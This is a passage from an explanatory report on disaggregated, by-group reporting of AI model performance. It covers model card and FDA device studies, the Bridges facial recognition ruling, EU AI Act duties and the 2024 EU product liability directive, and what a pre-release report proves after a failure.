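Many developers now publish model cards, but far fewer publish results by group. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of model cards, examined Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In October 2022, 32,111 of the site's 74,970 models (43%) had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Only 15.4% of the cards had an evaluation section, and about a quarter of those sections contained results, mostly averages over a whole test set.

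Assembling labeled test data for each group takes much more work than writing the model card. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models in about 40 minutes each, and downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with downloads of similar models.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that, in a sample of 100 Hugging Face cards, over 90% included evaluation metrics and about 60% named uses to avoid. The figure for metrics doesn't prove that practice has improved since 2022, because 100 selected cards are not comparable with all 32,111. It also counts cards that give only a single average, without results by group.

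The largest developers seem to have become less open overall. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the drop may come from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team made several criteria stricter and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. The index covers many topics, from training data to use after release, so its average can't show how many companies publish results by group.

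The best counts of how often results are reported by group come from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary of the evidence for each device it allows on the market. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews the summaries for 691 AI devices cleared up to July 2023. Only 60 summaries (8.7%) gave performance by group: 49 by sex, 37 by age and 17 by race or ethnicity. The share rose from 2.5% before 2021 to 19.3% afterwards.

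The FDA has since authorized many more devices, reaching 1,614 authorizations by June 2026 (*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*), so Lin and colleagues' study covers fewer than half of them. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 43.5% of summaries for the 168 devices authorized in 2024 reported patients' sex and 15.5% their race or ethnicity. These figures look better than the earlier ones, but they describe who was in the test, not how well the device worked for them. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) found information on sex subgroups for 145 of the 505 devices with a clinical study, but do not make clear whether this means results or only numbers of patients. Another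 218 devices had no clinical study. Makers bring most AI devices to the US market by showing that they are equivalent to an existing product, which often requires no new clinical evidence.

Developers may publish group results in journals instead. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies of radiology products on the market. Of these, 392 described the patients by sex, age or ethnicity, but only 77 (14% of the 545) gave both the size of the groups and the results for them. Only eight did so for race or ethnicity. The review found no clear increase in this reporting over time, though a modest increase is within its margin of error. Studies paid for by the manufacturer were about as likely as others to include group results.

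Japan's regulator publishes even less about these differences. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no results by age, sex or ethnicity for any of the approved products. Three products had results by scanner brand, and one of these detected 65% of lung nodules on one brand's images and 69% on another's.

Walston and colleagues also calculated how much an average could hide. If a product finds 84% of cases overall and women have 47% of the cases, its sensitivity for women could be as low as

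1 − (1 − 0.84) / 0.47 = 66%

This is the worst case, in which the product misses no men. If a group has 14% of the cases, the product could miss all of them and still have the same average sensitivity.

Many existing tests are too small to rule out large gaps between groups. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, a study needs roughly 139 sick patients in each group. Walston and colleagues estimate that 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they checked may be too small to compare men and women. Among the FDA summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300 patients. If a tenth of them had the disease, about 15 patients of each sex would be sick, and each sex's sensitivity would have a margin of error of about 15 points. Publishing separate results for men and women would then mostly show that the test needed more patients.

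## What an earlier report proves after a failure

After a model fails, the developer, the model's users and the people harmed may disagree about whether anyone could have foreseen the failure. A report of results by group, published before release, is evidence on that question. How much it proves depends on what it contains and who received it.

### Five conditions for an anticipated failure

An anticipated failure is one that a dated document predicted for the group and conditions in which it later occurred. To hold someone responsible for ignoring the prediction, we also need to know that they received it. That gives five conditions:

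1. The document is older than the failure, and nobody has altered it since.
2. It names the group that the model later failed.
3. It gives a measure of performance for that group, with its uncertainty.
4. It covers the conditions in which people used the model, such as the equipment and the decision threshold.
5. It reached the people who decided to use the model, while they could still decide otherwise.

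In the fictional model card for skin cancer, the program missed 22% of cancers in darker skin, with an interval of 13% to 34%. If a similar clinic later found that the program missed 25%, readers of the card could have expected the failure. If it missed 60%, they could have expected a high miss rate but not one nearly that high, and something else must explain much of the failure.

The card also listed photographs taken at home as untested. If the program failed on those, the card would prove that the developer knew it had no evidence about them, even though the card had not predicted the failure. That knowledge may matter just as much as a prediction in deciding who was responsible.

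Three other kinds of warning fall short in different ways:

| Warning before the failure | Right group | Measure | Conditions of use | Reached those who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Performance may vary" in the manual | No | No | No | Yes |
| Correct forecast left in the developer's files | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gap reported for a different group | No | For the wrong group | Yes | Yes |

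The statement "performance may vary" is true of every model, so no result could prove it wrong. A long list of groups for which the model might do badly has much the same weakness. If a model has ten groups of users, a report that names nine at random has a 90% chance of including the one that later does worst, compared with 10% for a report that names only one. A correct guess from the longer list is therefore very weak evidence of foresight.

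A correct forecast that the developer never shared proves that the failure was foreseeable and that somebody at the developer foresaw it. It doesn't prove that the hospital ignored a warning, and the developer would have to explain why it didn't share the forecast. A warning can also reach only some of the people who need it. UK police chiefs, for example, learned of the face-search bias more than a year before the data protection regulator did.

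An accurate report of a gap does not predict a later failure if the failure affects a different group. In Amsterdam's welfare model, for example, the bias against non-Dutch applicants had reversed by the pilot. Such a report can even do harm if staff watch only the group named in it. The reported gap must also be for the same outcome as the failure. DeepMind published a gap between women and men for any kidney injury, whereas the reconstructed model's gap at Michigan was for severe injury.

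### The argument for reporting in advance

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Old test data make this worse, because a critic can search them for gaps. If the critic checks 20 groups and each has an independent 5% chance of showing a "significant" gap by luck, the chance of finding at least one is 64%. So after a failure, a critic can often find a warning sign that nobody had good reason to notice at the time. A developer can likewise search for a measure on which the group looked fine. A report published beforehand limits both kinds of searching, because it records which gaps the developer took seriously. This works only if every version stays available, because otherwise a developer could publish several reports and later cite whichever one fits.

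Another premise is that users can act on a known gap before it hurts anyone. A clinic can give the affected group a second test, change the threshold or decline to use the model. This premise is the most likely to fail in practice, because someone has to read the report and have an alternative. The UK police chiefs acted on their results by group for only a month.

The last premise is that someone who knew of a gap, could have acted on it and went ahead anyway owes the people affected a justification. There may be a good one, as in the heart-attack example, where closing the gap would have harmed the group it was meant to help.

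The argument holds only for tests large enough to measure something. A table based on a handful of patients can't establish what anyone knew.

### Three objections to disclosure

A published breakdown of results by group can make a doubtful system look approved. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, call this risk "bias laundering". An institution makes a political choice about what to predict, its staff turn that choice into a technical target, and an audit of the model then gives the choice authority.

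A commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care predicted future costs instead of medical need. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A target closer to medical need would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. Test results broken down by race could easily have missed this problem if they only measured how well the model predicted cost.

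Results by group can't justify a system's purpose, but that isn't a reason for developers to withhold them. Ragnedda and Ruiu consider audits necessary, and would also ask who chose the objective, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision.

Disclosure can also shift blame to people who are less able to prevent the harm. If a card lists children as untested and a clinic uses the program on a child, the developer can cite the card in its defense. That defense is reasonable if the clinic had the card, understood it and had another way to examine the child, but much less so if the clinic had no alternative. It does not answer a complaint from the child, who never saw the card.

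In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, Runquist (2026) argues that health system leaders have the most direct leverage because they decide which tools to buy. Runquist urges them to demand transparency from vendors and supplies sample contract clauses. Runquist also proposes a separate, tiered approach for small hospital systems and those that mainly serve poor patients, presumably because they have less money and bargaining power.

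The third objection is that a developer who tests by group creates evidence against itself. Suppose two companies sell equally flawed programs, but only one tests its program and records the flaw. If both programs miss a cancer, the first company's files prove that it knew about the flaw, while the second can plead ignorance. If courts punish only companies that knew, it is safer for a company not to test.

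This is a good argument against making liability depend on knowledge, but not against testing, because the law can also treat a failure to check as a fault. An English court did so in a 2020 case about a police force.

### Bridges: a duty to find out

South Wales Police used live facial recognition at about 50 public events between May 2017 and April 2019, with watchlists of 400 to 800 people. The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales Press Summary* (2020) puts the number of faces scanned at around 500,000. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had been near the cameras twice, took the force to court. He lost in 2019 but won on three of five grounds on appeal.

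One of those grounds was the public sector equality duty, the force's legal duty to consider equality. The lower court had found no breach because in April 2017 nobody had suggested that this software might be biased. The Court of Appeal replied in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020) that this was "to put the cart before the horse". The duty exists so that an authority does not overlook information by accident, so the authority must take reasonable steps to find out what it does not yet know. South Wales Police had never checked the software for bias or had anyone else check it.

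The judges reached this conclusion even though there was no clear evidence that the software was biased. The five conditions therefore miss a case like Bridges. There was no earlier report and no proven failure, so this was not an anticipated failure, but the force had still broken the law.

The court accepted none of the force's answers. The force pointed out that officers reviewed every match before acting, but the judges noted that people also make mistakes in recognizing strangers, and that a human check does not show whether the software is biased. The lower court had made allowance for this being a trial of the software. The appeal judges thought that gathering the relevant information was, if anything, more important during a trial.

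The force also relied on an officer's review of 290 alerts, which found no sign of bias:

| | Alerts | Correct | Wrong | Share of alerts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 82% |

These percentages are false discovery rates, and the rate for women is clearly higher. This may be partly because a number of the false alerts for women were mainly matches to two people on the watchlist whose faces had very common features. But the court's main criticism was that nobody knew how many men and women had walked past the cameras, because the system deleted the faces that didn't match.

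Without those numbers, the review can't show which sex had the higher false positive rate. If the crowds were half men, the rate was about 48% higher for men. If they were 60% men, the rates were almost equal, and if they were 75% men, the rate for women was double the rate for men. The figures for ethnicity have the same problem. About 205 of the 208 wrong alerts were for people the officer classed as white north European, but we can learn little from the other three without knowing the size of each group in the crowd.

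The supplier's evidence did not help the force either. A manager said that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but that the details were commercially sensitive. The judges found the secrecy understandable but held that a public authority cannot delegate its duty to a supplier. Anil Jain, an expert witness for Bridges, said that checking for bias would require at least the makeup of the training data. That seems too strong, because the National Physical Laboratory later tested the police database search without needing access to the training data.

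Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, see the case as settling whether the government or the person affected has to test a government algorithm. The case places much of that burden on the government. However, the duty doesn't bind private developers, and it governs only how public authorities reach a decision. A force that tests its software, finds a gap and considers it seriously may still choose to go ahead. The remedy was also modest, a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully.

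### The EU's duties have not started yet

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, will require much more of private developers. Three of its articles bear directly on results by group for "high-risk" systems:

- Article 10 covers data. In the wording that activeMind.legal reproduces, developers must look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, try to prevent them, and identify gaps in the data. Davenport, in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, quotes the requirement that the data be "sufficiently representative" and, where applicable, have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used.
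- Article 13 covers the instructions that come with a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, they must give the expected accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. They must also give performance for specific groups "when appropriate".
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life. The European Commission's *Article 15* adds that developers must declare the level and the measures they used in the instructions.

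None of these duties applies in December 2026. They were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include decisions about welfare benefits. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

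Many older systems will be exempt for longer. If a developer puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. A private clinic that starts using an old, unchanged model on a very different population would therefore not seem to trigger the duties, even though the model's accuracy might fall sharply.

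Instructions that comply with Article 13 could meet most of the five conditions, since they come with the product and go to the organization using it. But the article requires results by group only "when appropriate", so a developer could dispute whether it must report them at all, and the article does not mention statistical uncertainty. It also does not require the developer to give the instructions to patients or benefit applicants.

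Developers of high-risk AI systems may process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data would not work. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A useful change, already in effect, extends this permission to organizations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems, but does not require them to check for bias.

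### Weaker duties in the United States

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices recommends that makers report performance for subgroups of patients, and includes a sample model card. FDA guidance is not legally binding, even in final form, so it does not create a duty to publish such results.

A federal rule went further. From the start of 2025, it required makers of certified health record software to give users information about the predictive models they supplied, including measures of validity and fairness. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these requirements, so a hospital that wants to rely on them should check whether the repeal has become final. Runquist, writing in November 2026, describes federal requirements as being narrowed, which makes the terms a hospital can secure by contract more important.

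### Product liability from 9 December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets new rules for compensating people harmed by defective products. The rules cover products put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still covers older ones. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the new rules into national law. The directive counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

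A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the maker presented the product, its foreseeable uses and the specific needs of the group it is meant for. A model that works badly for one group is therefore not automatically defective, but a maker that sells it as suitable for everyone will find that poor performance harder to defend.

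The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. A patient whose cancer a program missed might have a claim, but someone wrongly flagged by a welfare model probably would not, unless the investigation caused a recognized psychological illness.

Injured people usually can't see a developer's test results. Under the new rules, a claimant whose evidence makes the claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and courts can protect trade secrets. If the developer doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the developer proves otherwise.

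This gives a developer a reason to hand over an existing report of results by group. It has less effect on a developer that never tested, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence the developer has. In that case the claimant may have to rely on another presumption, which applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Once the AI Act's duties begin, a court will also presume a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm in question.

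A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" when the product went on sale or while the developer still controlled it. The developer's own ignorance isn't enough, so it can't use this defense if it chose not to run an ordinary disaggregated evaluation that would have revealed the gap. That removes much of the advantage of staying ignorant. A developer that keeps updating its software is judged against knowledge that keeps growing. Countries may keep or introduce rules that withdraw the defense, though new rules must be limited to specific categories of product.

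The directive also prevents a developer from using a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. That liability is not reduced when a third party, such as a hospital, contributed to the harm, though it may be reduced if the injured person was at fault.

### How a report by group could help either side

A published performance gap is good evidence for a claimant that the defect was discoverable. It also helps the claimant show that the harm was of a kind the defect typically causes. If the claimant shows this, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm.

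The size of the gap affects how convincing that link is. In the fictional skin cancer card, the program missed 22% of cancers in darker skin and 9% in lighter skin. If equal performance would have prevented the extra misses without causing others, about 60% of the missed cancers in darker skin were due to the gap. Across the interval for the 22% figure, that share ranges from about a third to three quarters. Because it could be below half, the card alone does not establish that the gap probably caused a particular patient's missed diagnosis. DeepMind's kidney model missed 55.2% of episodes in women and 44% in men. By the same calculation, only about one in five of the missed episodes in women was due to the gap.

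A report could help a developer by showing that the developer had warned against the use that caused the harm, or that the program worked well for the claimant's group. A warning could affect what safety people were entitled to expect, especially if it was specific and prominent. A test that found no gap would give some support to the claim that a defect could not have been discovered if the test was large, but almost none if it included only 22 patients from the group.

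A claimant generally has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is liable. By the time a case reaches court, a developer that used people's ethnicity to check for bias may have long since had to delete those records. The counts in a dated report could then be the only evidence either side has left of how well the program worked for each ethnic group.
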